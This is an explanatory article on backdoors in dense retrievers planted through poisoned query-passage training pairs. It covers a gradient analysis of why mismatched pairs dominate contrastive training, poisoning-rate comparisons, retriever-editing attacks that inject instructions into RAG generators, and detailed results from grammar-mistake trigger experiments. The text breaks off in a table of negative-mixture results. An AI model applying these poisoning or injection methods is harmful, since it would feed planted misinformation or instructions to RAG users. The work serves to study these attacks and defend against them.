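# Backdoors planted in dense retrievers through poisoned training data

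## How dense retrievers are trained and what a backdoor in one is

A dense retriever is a search model that turns queries and passages into vectors (lists of numbers) and returns the passages whose vectors lie closest to the query's. Developers use dense retrievers in search engines and in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a language model answers a question using passages that the retriever supplies. The retriever learns which texts should lie close together by training on examples, mostly pairs of a query and a passage that answers it.

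Because a dense retriever learns from example pairs, someone who adds or alters some of them can train a backdoor into it. The retriever then returns passages of the attacker's choice for queries with a certain feature, called the trigger, and handles other queries normally.

### From a query to a list of passages

Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, give the example of a user who asks who the bad guy is in The Lord of the Rings. A passage in the collection names Sala Baker as the actor who played "the villain Sauron". A keyword search engine struggles to find this passage because it doesn't contain the words "bad guy". A dense retriever can find it if training has given "bad guy" and "villain" similar vectors.

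Before any query arrives, a neural network called the passage encoder converts every passage into a vector, and the system stores the vectors in an index. Karpukhin and colleagues did this for 21,015,324 passages, each a block of 100 words from the English Wikipedia, with 768 numbers per vector. When a query arrives, a query encoder converts it into a vector of the same length. The similarity score of a query and a passage is the dot product of their vectors, computed by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The system returns the k passages with the highest scores, where k is usually small. Karpukhin and colleagues used 20 to 100.

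In a RAG system, these top-k passages go to the generator, the language model that reads them and writes the answer. The retriever ranks passages by vector similarity and doesn't check whether they are true or even on topic, so it will send the generator an advertisement if the advertisement's vector is close enough to the query's.

*Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) both use one encoder for queries and passages. They compare vectors by cosine similarity, which ignores their length and compares only their direction. *Backdoored Retrievers for Prompt Injection Attacks on Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Clop and Teglia, 2024) instead freezes the passage encoder and trains only the query encoder, so poisoned training data can move query vectors toward a planted passage's vector but cannot move the passage's vector.

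### How training shapes the vectors

Developers usually adapt a general language model into a dense retriever by contrastive fine-tuning. Each training example contains a query and a passage paired with it, called the positive. Training then adjusts the encoders step by step to reduce the loss, a formula whose value falls as the query becomes more similar to its positive and less similar to other passages, called negatives.

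Collections of questions and answers normally supply the positives. The easiest source of negatives is the training batch, the group of examples that the model processes together. For each query, the passages that belong to the other queries in the batch serve as in-batch negatives. Karpukhin and colleagues trained with batches of 128, so every query got 127 negatives with almost no extra computation.

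Most in-batch negatives are easy to tell from the right passage. For a query about Tolkien's villains, training on a passage about a Dalai Lama's birthplace does little to improve the retriever. Developers therefore add hard negatives, which are passages chosen because they resemble the right one. Karpukhin and colleagues used BM25, a standard keyword-ranking formula, to find passages that shared most of the query's words but did not contain the answer. For the same query, that might be a passage about who directed the Lord of the Rings films. Their best model was trained with in-batch negatives and one BM25 negative per query.

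This kind of training needs little data. On questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches, a retriever trained on 1,000 examples already beat BM25. With the full training set, the top 20 passages contained the answer for 78.4% of test questions, against 59.1% for BM25. This is a reason to take poisoning seriously, since encoders that learn a general skill from 1,000 examples might learn a narrow extra one from fewer.

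Current models train on far more than a thousand pairs, usually in two stages. Zhang and colleagues describe it as common practice to train first on a large, noisy collection and then on a smaller one of higher quality. Their first stage used about 150 million pairs written by a language model. For the second, they selected about 12 million, keeping synthetic pairs only if the query and passage had a cosine similarity above 0.7. Such a filter would probably remove a pair whose passage is unrelated to its query. Tateno (2026), in *Bekko Embedding*, trained very small multilingual retrievers on about 1.1 billion pairs and then fine-tuned them with hard negatives, all on a single graphics processor.

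Google trains Gemini Embedding 2 in broadly the same way. Shanbhogue and colleagues first train the model on many "potentially noisy" pairs, using large batches to reduce the effect of the noise. They then fine-tune it on a wide range of tasks, many of them with hard negatives, and average the weights of several fine-tuning runs.

*EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent variation with three training stages. It begins almost entirely with distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the vectors of a larger one, and contrastive training becomes prominent only in the last stage. The distillation loss compares each text with the larger model's vector for that same text, so it doesn't depend on which query is paired with which passage. A false pairing planted in the distillation stage should therefore teach the small model very little, though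 this is inferred from the form of the loss, not measured.

An attacker's pairs could in principle enter at either stage. Few people will look at any one pair among a billion in the first stage, but later training on cleaner data might weaken its effect.

### What makes a retriever backdoored

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) defines backdoor attacks in general as a form of data poisoning after which a model performs almost identically to an unpoisoned one, except when the hidden trigger is present. Before *Whispers in Grammars* (Long, Deng and colleagues, 2024), most research on backdoors in language processing dealt with classifiers, which assign labels to texts. That paper extended the idea to dense retrievers, where the attacker has to change a ranking because there is no label to change.

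One definition of a backdoor in a dense retriever sets two requirements. When a query contains the trigger, the retriever must rank the attacker's passages among the top results. On all other queries, it must keep those passages out of the top results and perform about as well as a clean retriever, or it will soon look broken to whoever runs it.

Users can set off a backdoor without knowing that it exists, because the trigger can be something they would type anyway rather than a secret password. Long and colleagues use ordinary grammar mistakes as the trigger, and Clop and Teglia use a whole topic, such as Alzheimer's disease.

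The poisoned pairs, which are those the attacker added or altered, can be clean-label or mismatched. Long and colleagues put grammar mistakes into a query and the passage that answers it. This pair is clean-label because the match is still correct and only the trigger is new. The retriever learns to associate mistakes in queries with mistakes in passages, so any passage with enough mistakes can later climb the ranking. Clop and Teglia instead pair queries on their chosen topic with a document of their own. This pair is mismatched because the attacker chooses the document without regard to relevance, and it ties the trigger to that one document.

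Besides poisoning the training data, attackers need the passage they want returned to be in the searched collection, because a retriever can return only what the collection contains. Long and colleagues planted 10,000 passages, and Clop and Teglia planted one. In the targeted attack in *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026), the attacker instead picks a document that the collection already holds.

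Researchers measure success on triggered queries by the attack success rate at k (ASR@k), the share of those queries with at least one attacker passage among the first k results. If 150 of 200 triggered queries return an attacker passage in the top five, ASR@5 is 75%. If the attacker passages never ranked above fourth, ASR@1 would be zero. ASR@k never falls as k grows, so an ASR@50 from one paper can't be compared directly with an ASR@5 from another.

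ASR@k also needs a baseline, because retrievers sometimes return planted passages by chance. When Long and colleagues ran ordinary Natural Questions queries through a clean retriever, about 2% of them returned a planted passage in the top 50. The term "attack success rate" can also refer to different measures. Clop and Teglia report one rate for the retriever and another for the complete system, where an attack succeeds only if the generator follows the instructions in the planted document. The retriever's rate can be near 100% even when the generator ignores those instructions.

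The usual measure for normal queries is retrieval accuracy, the share of queries with the right passage in the top k results. Long and colleagues add a stricter measure, safe retrieval accuracy, which counts a query only if the top k results include the right passage and no attacker passages. It detects backdoors that also return attacker passages for normal queries, which retrieval accuracy can miss.

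### Two poisoning rates

Papers on this subject report two percentages that are easy to confuse. The training poisoning rate is the share of training pairs that the attacker poisoned. The corpus poisoning rate is the share of passages in the searched collection that the attacker planted.

Suppose a company trains its retriever on 10,000 pairs, 1,000 of which an attacker supplied, and then uses it to search 2,000,000 passages, 20 of which the attacker planted. The training poisoning rate is 10%, and the corpus poisoning rate is 0.001%. Both rates describe the same attack, so the choice of which to report can make it sound larger or smaller.

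The abstract of Long and colleagues' paper gives a corpus poisoning rate of "only 0.048%", which is 10,000 of the 21 million passages in the searched collection. The backdoor came from the training data, where they poisoned 20% of the pairs in the main experiments, a figure the abstract leaves out. In a training set as large as the one Karpukhin and colleagues used for Natural Questions, with 58,880 questions, 20% would be nearly 11,800 pairs. A reader who knows only the abstract could easily conclude that poisoning a tiny share of the data was enough to install the backdoor.

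Another weakness of the corpus rate is that it depends heavily on the size of the collection. Clop and Teglia planted one document in each of their two tests, which was about 0.03% of a medical collection of 3,633 documents and about 0.00002% of a general collection of more than five million. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, the corpus rate was zero, but about 9.1% of the training examples were poisoned. The training rate and the number of poisoned pairs are better measures of how hard it is to install a backdoor.

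### What the attacker has to control

Training data is only one way to make a retriever return the wrong passages, and the alternatives ask for quite different powers.

| Attack | What the attacker must control | What the attacker can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Writing adversarial passages for an unmodified retriever | Some passages in the searched collection; in the white-box version, also a copy of the retriever's weights | The training data, and any change to the model |
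| Poisoning training pairs | Some of the pairs the victim trains on, and usually at least one passage in the collection | The weights and the training settings |
| Editing a retriever's weights directly | A copy of the weights, a way to get the edited copy into use, and often some passages in the collection | The original training data |
| Publishing a finished backdoored model | The whole training run, and a victim who adopts the result | The victim's own systems and, in some versions, the collection |

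The first attack leaves the model unchanged and relies only on the text of the passages. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) tests a white-box attacker, who has the model's weights and can calculate which word changes will raise a passage's score. It also tests a weaker attacker, who lacks the weights and doesn't train a stand-in model. Long and colleagues turned to backdoors partly because, they argue, passages written by calculating word changes look unnatural and are easy to filter out. Clop and Teglia used a simpler method. They had ChatGPT write passages on the target topic, which worked fairly well for Alzheimer's disease but much less well for the broader topic of nutrition.

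An attacker can also edit a retriever's weights directly, without poisoning its training data. *DisarmRAG* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) edits a retriever so that a chosen query returns an instruction for the generator not to check the retrieved passages against its own knowledge. The edit changes performance on BEIR, a standard retrieval benchmark, by less than 1%. *Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents CAREAttack, which calculates the weight changes for a batch of 100 target queries. On one dataset, it raised the average number of attacker passages in the top five from 1.87 to 4.84. Both methods target queries that the attacker listed in advance, whereas a trigger should also work on queries the attacker has never seen.

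Attacks on the retriever itself make up a small part of the research so far. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 64 attack papers by the point at which the attacker first acts. It places 42 under content planted before retrieval and only five under manipulation of the query, the ranking or the retriever. The division is imprecise, since the 42 include Clop and Teglia's poisoned training set.

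The distinction between poisoning training pairs and publishing a finished model is harder to apply, because many experiments train on poisoned pairs but assume an attacker who publishes the finished model. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu and colleagues mix 2,752 poisoned examples into 27,500 clean ones, but their attacker also runs the training and releases the model. Such an attacker can choose how many poisoned examples to use, how heavily to weight them and how long to train. Poisoning 9.1% of the training data was enough for an attacker with this control, but that is weak evidence of how few poisoned examples an outsider would need.

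Researchers disagree about how to classify some experiments. Long and colleagues present theirs as an attack through data alone, with no access to the model or to the details of its training. Clop and Teglia describe the same work as an attack in which the victim must adopt the attacker's compromised model. The experiment's design favors the first reading, since Long and colleagues varied the choice of negatives because an outsider would not control it. But a poisoning rate of 20% is much more plausible for an attacker who owns the training set.

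Liu and colleagues argue that training-data poisoning is often impractical because open models are rarely released with their original training data. This objection is strong for existing models, since an attacker can't poison training that is already over. It is weaker when an attacker adds pairs to a public collection before the next model is trained. That attacker only needs to write to a small part of the data and never has to see the rest, so the threat depends on where developers get their pairs and how closely they check them.

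## Why a few contradictory pairs can move a retriever

A few poisoned pairs among thousands of clean ones can change a retriever only if each has much more influence than an average clean pair. The contrastive loss gives a reason to expect this. The examples a model gets most wrong change it most during training, and a pair that joins a query to an irrelevant passage is about as wrong as an example can be.

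The formula gives the exact strength of this effect for a single query, but not the number of pairs an attack needs. That number depends on how far a change made for one query carries over to others, which only experiments can determine.

### The loss and its gradient

Let q be the query's vector, d₊ the positive's vector and dⱼ the vector of the j-th negative. The similarities are the dot products s₊ = q·d₊ and sⱼ = q·dⱼ. The loss for this query is

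L = −log [ exp(s₊/τ) / ( exp(s₊/τ) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ) ) ]

The developer usually fixes the temperature, τ, in advance. A small τ magnifies differences in similarity. The fraction in square brackets is p, the softmax probability of the positive. It is close to 1 when the positive's similarity is much higher than every negative's, and close to 0 when some negative's similarity is much higher than the positive's. Each negative has a probability pⱼ of the same form, and all the probabilities add up to 1.

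The logarithm of a fraction splits into two parts, so L = −s₊/τ + log( exp(s₊/τ) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ) ). Differentiating gives −(1 − p)/τ for the positive's similarity and pⱼ/τ for each negative's. Since the derivative of q·d with respect to q is d, the gradient for the query vector is

∂L/∂q = −(1/τ) [ (1 − p) d₊ − Σⱼ pⱼ dⱼ ]

Training moves q against the gradient, pulling it towards the positive with weight 1 − p and pushing it away from each negative with weight pⱼ. *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (2020) derives these weights and notes that the pull equals the sum of the pushes. *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) gives the same gradient for the query vector. If the retriever uses cosine similarity, the part of the movement that would only lengthen or shorten q drops out, but the weights stay the same.

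With a single negative, the weight of the pull is

1 − p = 1 / ( 1 + exp((s₊ − s₁)/τ) )

It depends only on the positive's lead over the negative, divided by the temperature.

### A fitted pair and a poisoned pair

*Towards Better Understanding of Contrastive Sentence Representation Learning* (2024) describes τ = 0.05 as a common setting, and *Your Prompt Should Do More* (2026) also uses it. Suppose the retriever has already learned a clean pair, so that the query's similarity is 0.8 with its positive and 0.4 with the negative. Dividing the difference of 0.4 by this τ gives 8, so the weight is 1/(1 + e⁸), or about 0.0003.

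In a mismatched poisoned pair, the query might have a similarity of only 0.2 with the attacker's passage and 0.6 with a relevant passage that serves as the negative. The lead is then −0.4 and the weight is about 0.9997, so the poisoned pair pulls on its query about 3,000 times as hard as the clean pair does.

*Robust Contrastive Learning against Noisy Views* (Chuang, Hjelm and colleagues, 2022) reaches the same conclusion about accidental errors. It shows that the loss emphasises positive pairs with low scores, which speeds up learning when the pairs are correct but gives too much weight to false ones.

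The factor of 3,000 depends heavily on the temperature. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) trains a dense retriever with τ = 0.02, at which the same similarities give a ratio of about 485 million. With τ = 1, the ratio is only 1.5. The loss formula in Clop and Teglia's paper uses cosine similarity without a temperature, which is equivalent to τ = 1, yet their backdoor worked almost every time. Either their code used a temperature missing from the formula, or an attack can succeed without a large advantage in weight. Their paper doesn't give the number of poisoned pairs, so we can't tell whether a large number of them made up for a small advantage.

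The comparison also overstates the attacker's advantage because it assumes that the retriever has learned all the clean pairs well. If it still ranked the positive and the negative equally on 1% of them, those pairs would each have a weight of 0.5, and the poisoned pair's advantage over the average clean pair would fall to a factor of about 190. Common optimisers (the procedures that use gradients to update the model) also rescale or cap large gradients, so a poisoned pair can dominate its batch without causing an update 3,000 times as large as usual.

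Clean pairs also limit the effect of poisoned ones. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) points out that clean pairs from the same category have similar gradients, which add up to a strong combined pull. Poisoned pairs don't resemble those clean pairs and get no help from them. A backdoor can form only if the poisoned pairs reinforce one another through the trigger they share.

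### How the advantage disappears

As the retriever learns a poisoned pair, the attacker's passage catches up with the relevant one and the weight falls. The weight is 0.98 when the attacker's passage trails by 0.2, and 0.5 when the two are level. It drops to 0.12 when the attacker's passage leads by 0.1, to 0.018 when it leads by 0.2, and to 0.0003, the weight of the clean pair, when it leads by 0.4. The poisoned pair therefore influences the retriever strongly until the attacker's passage overtakes the relevant one, which is roughly what the attacker needs.

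A few poisoned pairs can change an image–text model quickly. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Better Safe than Sorry*, trained such a model from scratch with 0.01% of the data poisoned. After one pass through the data, they could no longer separate the poisoned pairs from the clean ones by similarity. Their defence has to keep most poisoned pairs out from the start, because a single pass over them can be enough for the attack to succeed.

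A large initial weight makes learning fast, but it doesn't determine which passage finally ranks higher. Suppose m poisoned pairs label the attacker's passage as the positive and the right passage as the negative, n clean pairs do the reverse, and the encoder gives all their queries the same embedding. The total loss is lowest when the softmax probability of the attacker's passage is m/(m + n). Its similarity to the query then exceeds the right passage's by τ log(m/n), which is positive only if the poisoned pairs outnumber the clean ones. With 10 poisoned pairs, 100 clean ones and τ = 0.05, the attacker's passage scores 0.115 lower than the right one.

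Under these assumptions, the attack's success depends on how many poisoned pairs there are relative to the clean pairs whose queries contain the trigger, not relative to the whole training set. Ten poisoned pairs could be plenty for a phrase that appears in no clean query and far too few for a popular topic. The attack may also be easier than the assumptions suggest, because clean pairs seldom have the attacker's passage as a negative, so they usually raise the right passage's score without lowering the attacker's. The conjecture is that the number of poisoned pairs needed grows with the number of clean queries that contain the trigger, not with the size of the training set. An experiment could test this by varying the two separately.

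### What more negatives change

Real batches contain many negatives, and their similarity to the query matters more than their number. The weights below come from the formula with τ = 0.05 and a query-positive similarity of 0.8 for the clean pair and 0.2 for the poisoned pair.

| Negatives | Weight of clean pair | Weight of poisoned pair | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hard negative, at 0.4 for the clean pair and 0.6 for the poisoned pair | 0.0003 | 0.9997 | 3,000 |
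| The same hard negative and 126 easy ones at 0.1 | 0.0004 | 0.9997 | 2,300 |
| 127 easy negatives at 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.945 | 9,000 |
| 127 hard negatives, all at 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.041 | almost 1 | 24 |

Hard negatives give clean pairs more weight, which reduces the attacker's advantage. But a poisoned pair labels the attacker's passage as the right one, so if the developer mines hard negatives for its query, the search will tend to return passages that really do answer it. Training then pushes the query away from those passages as well as towards the attacker's.

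Many developers filter out negatives that are suspiciously similar to the query, since these may be unlabelled correct answers. *Your Prompt Should Do More* leaves this filter out because it would remove the difficult examples that the training is meant to include. For a mismatched poisoned pair, the filter would probably remove the relevant passage from the negatives. Training would then stop pushing the query away from its true answer, but would still pull it towards the attacker's passage almost as strongly. In the second row of the table, removing the relevant passage lowers the poisoned pair's weight only from 0.9997 to 0.945, because the 126 easy negatives remain.

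### Binding a trigger to one passage

In the mismatched design, each pair starts with a weight close to 1 and pulls its query toward the same vector, that of the attacker's passage. In the combined update, the effects of the parts that differ between queries should partly cancel out, while those of the shared trigger should add up. This suggests that few pairs are enough, but how few is a conjecture, since the formula for one query doesn't show how the encoder generalises to another.

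Training can fit these pairs by moving the triggered queries towards the passage or the passage towards the queries. If the trigger is a topic, the queries already lie close together, so moving the passage near them may be enough. If the trigger is a word scattered over unrelated queries, the query encoder has to change, because no passage can have a cosine similarity above 0.2 with all of, say, 25 queries at right angles to one another.

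The design is unlikely to work for unrelated passages that the attacker plants later, because the loss pulls queries towards only one vector. A later passage benefits only if the encoder places it near the original passage, which it would probably do with a close paraphrase.

When two poisoned pairs land in the same batch, the attacker's passage is both the positive and a negative for each of the two queries. The pull still outweighs the push. If the batch contains n identical copies of the passage, the net pull is 1 − P, where P is the total probability of all the copies. The extra copies make the pull fade slightly earlier, as if the passage were already closer to the query by τ log n, which is 0.035 for two copies at τ = 0.05.

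Xu and colleagues avoid the apparent conflict by counting every copy of the target passage as a positive. If all n copies have the same vector, this lowers the loss by the constant log n and doesn't change the gradient. An outside attacker who can't change the loss function would therefore lose nothing by going without this correction.

### Turning the trigger into a matching feature

The clean-label design lacks the advantage in weight. Its passage answers its query, so the pair may have the same similarities as the fitted clean pair and the same weight of 0.0003. Under the formula, there is no reason to expect a few such pairs to have much effect, and this design plausibly needs many more pairs than the mismatched one. However, a clean-label pair is harder to filter. At a similarity of 0.8, it would pass the 0.7 threshold that Zhang and colleagues used.

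Experiments on images support the idea that the two designs learn differently. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) studies attacks in which the model learns the trigger and the ordinary content from the same poisoned examples. The loss on those examples tends to fall about as fast as the loss on clean ones. For mismatched pairs, the formula instead implies that the loss starts high and then falls steeply.

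Contrastive training readily learns easy matches, such as a trigger that appears in both the query and its passage. *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (2020) overlaid handwritten digits on photographs, so that both views of a photograph showed the same digit. As the number of distinct digits in the training set grew, the model got better at telling digits apart and much worse at recognising the objects in the photographs.

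*An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple model of such matches. It treats the vector of a triggered image as a mixture of (1 − α) parts content and α parts trigger. The similarity of two triggered images then has a content term multiplied by (1 − α)², a trigger term multiplied by α², and cross terms between one image's content and the other's trigger.

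The same model gives a rough estimate of how much weight a retriever would have to learn to give the trigger. The estimate assumes that the right passage has a similarity of 0.8 with the content of the query, that a planted passage has a similarity of 0, and that the trigger has the same direction in the query and the planted passage, at right angles to all content. The planted passage then ranks above the right one only if α is above about 0.52, so the trigger has to make up more than half of the mixture, which is a lot for a few grammar mistakes. Planting many passages makes this easier for the attacker, since some will overlap with the query in content and can rank first with a smaller α.

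The trigger term doesn't depend on content, so this design should work for passages the retriever never saw in training. Long and colleagues found that it did for film reviews to which they had added grammar mistakes.

When the triggers match, poisoned pairs weaken each other's effect, unlike in the mismatched design. Suppose matching triggers add the same amount to the similarity between any triggered query and any triggered passage. For a triggered query, this raises the similarity of the positive and every triggered negative equally, so the positive gains only on the clean negatives. Differentiating the loss with respect to that amount shows that the pull towards trigger matching is P/τ, where P is now the total probability of the clean negatives. This pull can shrink to almost zero, but triggered negatives can't reverse it.

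This can slow learning sharply. A training poisoning rate of 20% produces batches with about 102 clean negatives and 25 triggered ones. If all of them start at a similarity of 0.1, 80% of the query's pull at first strengthens trigger matching. Once matching has raised the triggered negatives to 0.4, with the positive at 0.8, only 1% of the pull does. Adding one clean hard negative at 0.7 raises the share to 94% and makes the pull towards trigger matching more than 1,000 times as strong.

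Clean hard negatives should therefore help this attack, and triggered in-batch negatives should hinder it. Long and colleagues observed both effects and also attribute them to poisoned examples pushing one another away. The derivation assumes that every trigger match adds the same amount, which is unlikely to be exactly true for 27 kinds of grammar mistake.

### Freezing the passage encoder

Training can fit a poisoned pair by moving either the query vector or the passage vector. Freezing the passage encoder leaves only the first option, but it doesn't change the gradient for the query vector. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, faced a similar pair of options when they attacked models that match images with captions. They wanted to corrupt the image encoder, but training could equally well have changed the caption encoder. They therefore paired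 the poisoned images with varied captions, which made changing the image vectors the simpler solution.

When the passage encoder is frozen, as in the experiments of Clop and Teglia, training can move only the query embeddings. This suits the mismatched design, because the embedding of the attacker's passage stays fixed and the query encoder only has to learn to map triggered queries close to it. Freezing also prevents the passage's embedding from drifting towards ordinary queries during training and exposing the backdoor.

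The clean-label attack is harder to make work because the query encoder can learn to match a trigger only if the frozen encoder already leaves some trace of it in the passage vectors. If passages with and without grammar mistakes have nearly the same vectors, the query encoder has nothing to match. This limit follows from the formula, but experiments are needed to show whether current encoders leave a strong enough trace of grammar mistakes.

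If a retriever instead uses one encoder for both queries and passages, a change that moves triggered queries towards the attacker's passage may also move relevant passages that contain the same words. Those passages would then move with the queries, which could protect the correct ranking. This too is a conjecture, and the effect might not occur if the retriever marks queries and passages with different instructions.

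### Published theory and its assumptions

Several papers prove results about poisoned or noisy contrastive learning, or about backdoors in simpler models. None of the results below covers a text retriever trained on query-passage pairs, so they support the argument only by analogy.

The closest results concern false pairs that arise by accident. A two-class loss is symmetric if its values for the two labels always add up to the same constant. Earlier work proved that symmetric losses tolerate wrong labels if fewer than half of the labels are wrong. Chuang and colleagues show that the standard contrastive loss is not symmetric and propose one that can be made symmetric. Their fully symmetric version gives the most weight to pairs that already match well, so it learns less from correct but difficult pairs. They tested the new loss on images, video and graphs. *An Inclusive Theoretical Framework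 of Robust Supervised Contrastive Loss against Label Noise* (2025) proves that, when training uses class labels, minimising the standard loss on noisy data need not give the same model as minimising it on clean data. These results mean that the standard loss is not guaranteed to tolerate false pairs, but they don't show that a few chosen pairs are enough to cause harm.

Theories of deliberate backdoors mostly assume image data. *CorruptEncoder* (2022) analyses how to make a contrastive image encoder associate a trigger with a chosen object. As *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) explains, the attack places the object and the trigger in different parts of one picture. Training takes two random crops of each picture as a positive pair, and sometimes one crop contains the object and the other the trigger. *Backdooring Self-Supervised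 Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) also relies on such crops. The optimal layouts of object and trigger have no counterpart in text retrieval, where whoever supplies the training pairs chooses both halves instead of relying on random crops.

Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026) prove in *BadCLIP++* that, for image–text models, the gradients of clean fine-tuning after the attack and of the backdoor objective point the same way, as long as the model's weights stay within a small region.

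*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) gives the most exact account of the trade-off between the amount of poison and the strength of the trigger. Cutting the poisoned share of the data by a factor of 100 requires a trigger ten times as strong if the model can't adapt its internal features, but only about three times as strong if it can. Accuracy on clean data hardly changes in either case. In experiments with neural networks on small image datasets, models that learn features also needed weaker triggers.

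The exact results are for a two-class classifier with normally distributed data, a squared-error loss and a single neuron. They assume that this neuron has already found the best direction for detecting the trigger. The theory doesn't include queries, negatives or temperature, so the 3,000-fold weight plays no part in it. For retrievers, it suggests testing whether a model fine-tuned in full learns the backdoor from fewer of the same poisoned pairs than a copy fine-tuned only in a final layer.

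## Experiments with grammar mistakes as the trigger

The first backdoor in a dense text retriever used clean-label pairs, which is a little surprising because the loss formula gives them no more weight than ordinary pairs. In *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Passage Retrievers for Disseminating Misinformation*, Long, Deng and colleagues (2024) trained a retriever to return badly written passages when the query contained grammar mistakes. They posted the paper in February 2024 and revised it until August 2025 under other titles, including *Whispers in Grammars*. The main results stayed the same, but the later text adds a second retriever, a control and more tests of defences.

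### Putting mistakes into the data

A backdoor would soon become obvious if nearly every query contained its trigger. Long and colleagues argue that grammar mistakes are common enough for users to set off the backdoor by accident, but not so common that they expose it. Their evidence on how often people make these mistakes is thin. The later version cites 39 mistakes per 100 words in social media posts and 13.5 in emails, but has no figure for search queries, which are shorter and often aren't sentences.

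The mistakes come from NUCLE, a collection of about 59,800 sentences from essays by students at the National University of Singapore. Annotators had corrected the essays and sorted the errors into 27 types. Long and colleagues reversed these corrections to introduce mistakes. If an annotator had changed "a" to "the", "a" became a possible wrong replacement for "the", with a probability based on how often students made that mistake. A replacement could also delete a word or insert one. After dropping rare cases, they had a table of 1,037 entries.

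A program then used this table to add grammar mistakes to both the question and the passage in 20% of the training pairs. In one example, the question is "Who starring in the movie Logan's Run?" and the passage calls the film "an 1976 American science fiction action films".

The team capped the error rate in each sentence at 10%, but the examples they print exceed it. "How tall is the actors who plays Hagrid during Harry Potter?" has two mistakes in 11 words, and two questions in the later version have two mistakes in six and seven words. Either the cap is loose for short questions or the examples aren't typical. If they are typical, the trigger is closer to broken English than to a small slip.

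Long and colleagues took 10,000 passages at random from the 21 million in Wikipedia, added mistakes in the same way and planted the results in the searched collection. They planted only this altered Wikipedia text in the main tests, although the paper's opening example shows an advertisement for a skirt. The planted passages make up only 0.048% of the collection but contain about a million words of bad English.

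The retriever was DPR, trained with Karpukhin and colleagues' original settings. Each query had 127 in-batch negatives and 128 BM25 hard negatives, because the queries in a batch shared their hard negatives. The temperature was 1, which is less mild for DPR than it would be with cosine similarity, because DPR's dot products can differ by much more than 2, the largest possible difference between two cosine similarities.

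### Results on five question sets

The tests used Natural Questions and four other standard question sets. WebQuestions comes from Google's query suggestions. TREC combines questions from a series of question-answering competitions with others from the web. TriviaQA consists of trivia questions, and annotators wrote the SQuAD questions while looking at a Wikipedia paragraph. In the table below, accuracy is the share of queries without added mistakes for which the right passage is in the top five.

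| Question set | Training questions | ASR@5, queries with mistakes | ASR@5, correct queries | Accuracy, unpoisoned retriever | Accuracy, backdoored retriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 70,100 | 52.22% | 1.46% | 33.48% | 34.06% |
| TriviaQA | 60,400 | 41.89% | 0.79% | 70.51% | 71.09% |
| Natural Questions | 58,900 | 18.92% | 0.53% | 68.50% | 67.37% |
| WebQuestions | 2,400 | 12.50% | 0.30% | 59.50% | 59.74% |
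| TREC | 1,100 | 8.79% | 0.43% | 69.88% | 68.88% |

The backdoor works but is far from reliable. On SQuAD, a query with mistakes was more likely to return an attacker passage in the top five than a query without mistakes was to return the right passage. On TREC, more than 90% of queries with mistakes returned no attacker passage in the top five. The attack succeeds much more often when the top 50 passages are counted, with ASR@50 ranging from 31.12% on TREC to 74.02% on SQuAD.

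In these rates, an attack counts as a success if the retriever returns any of the 10,000 planted passages. An attacker who wanted to spread one particular message would have to put it in a large share of those passages or accept a much lower success rate.

Across the five sets, success rises with the size of the training set, even though the training poisoning rate is 20% for all of them. If each retriever trained only on its own set, that rate means about 220 poisoned pairs for TREC and 14,000 for SQuAD. This fits the idea that the number of poisoned pairs matters more than their share, but it can't be the whole explanation, because TriviaQA and Natural Questions are nearly the same size and their success rates differ by a factor of two. Question length may also matter, since a cap set as a share of the words lets a longer question carry more mistakes, and so a stronger trigger.

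For grammatically correct queries, the backdoored retriever was about as accurate as the unpoisoned one. Long and colleagues say that it also excludes almost all the attacker's passages from the results for these queries. This is a fair description of the top five results but somewhat overstates the exclusion in longer lists. On SQuAD, 6.12% of correct queries returned an attacker passage in the top 50, compared with 1.77% for the unpoisoned retriever.

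Without poisoned training, the retriever returned planted passages for correct queries no more often than chance would predict. If planted passages were as likely to appear as any others, about 2.4% of queries would have one in the top 50 and 0.24% would have one in the top five. Across the five sets, the unpoisoned retriever's ASR@50 for correct queries was between 1.58% and 2.16%.

The later version also reports accuracy for queries with mistakes, which lets readers work out what a user would have received. On SQuAD, about 44% of these queries returned an attacker passage in the top five without the correct one, and another 9% returned both. On TriviaQA, 55% returned both in the top 50, and 18% returned an attacker passage without the correct one. A RAG system that retrieves many passages would therefore often give its generator the correct answer along with the planted text.

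On TREC, the backdoored retriever's top-five accuracy fell by 12.1 percentage points when the queries contained grammar mistakes. Planted passages caused at most 5.5 points of this fall, because only 5.5% of the queries returned an attacker passage without the right one. Most of the fall must have another cause, probably that the mistakes themselves move the query's vector away from the right passage.

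### The choice of negatives

Long and colleagues repeated the WebQuestions experiment with different mixtures of negatives, and the mixture mattered more than anything else they varied. In two of the runs, they also removed all poisoned passages from the negatives to see whether poisoned examples were weakening one another.

| Negatives per query | ASR@5, with mistakes | ASR@50, with mistakes | ASR@5, correct | ASR@50, correct | Top-5 accuracy, correct |
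|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 127 in-batch | 3.45% | 14.71% | 0.10% | 1.67% | 51.13% |
| 127 in-batch, poisoned ones removed | 8.42% | 25.69% | 1.03% | 7.04% | 46.41% |
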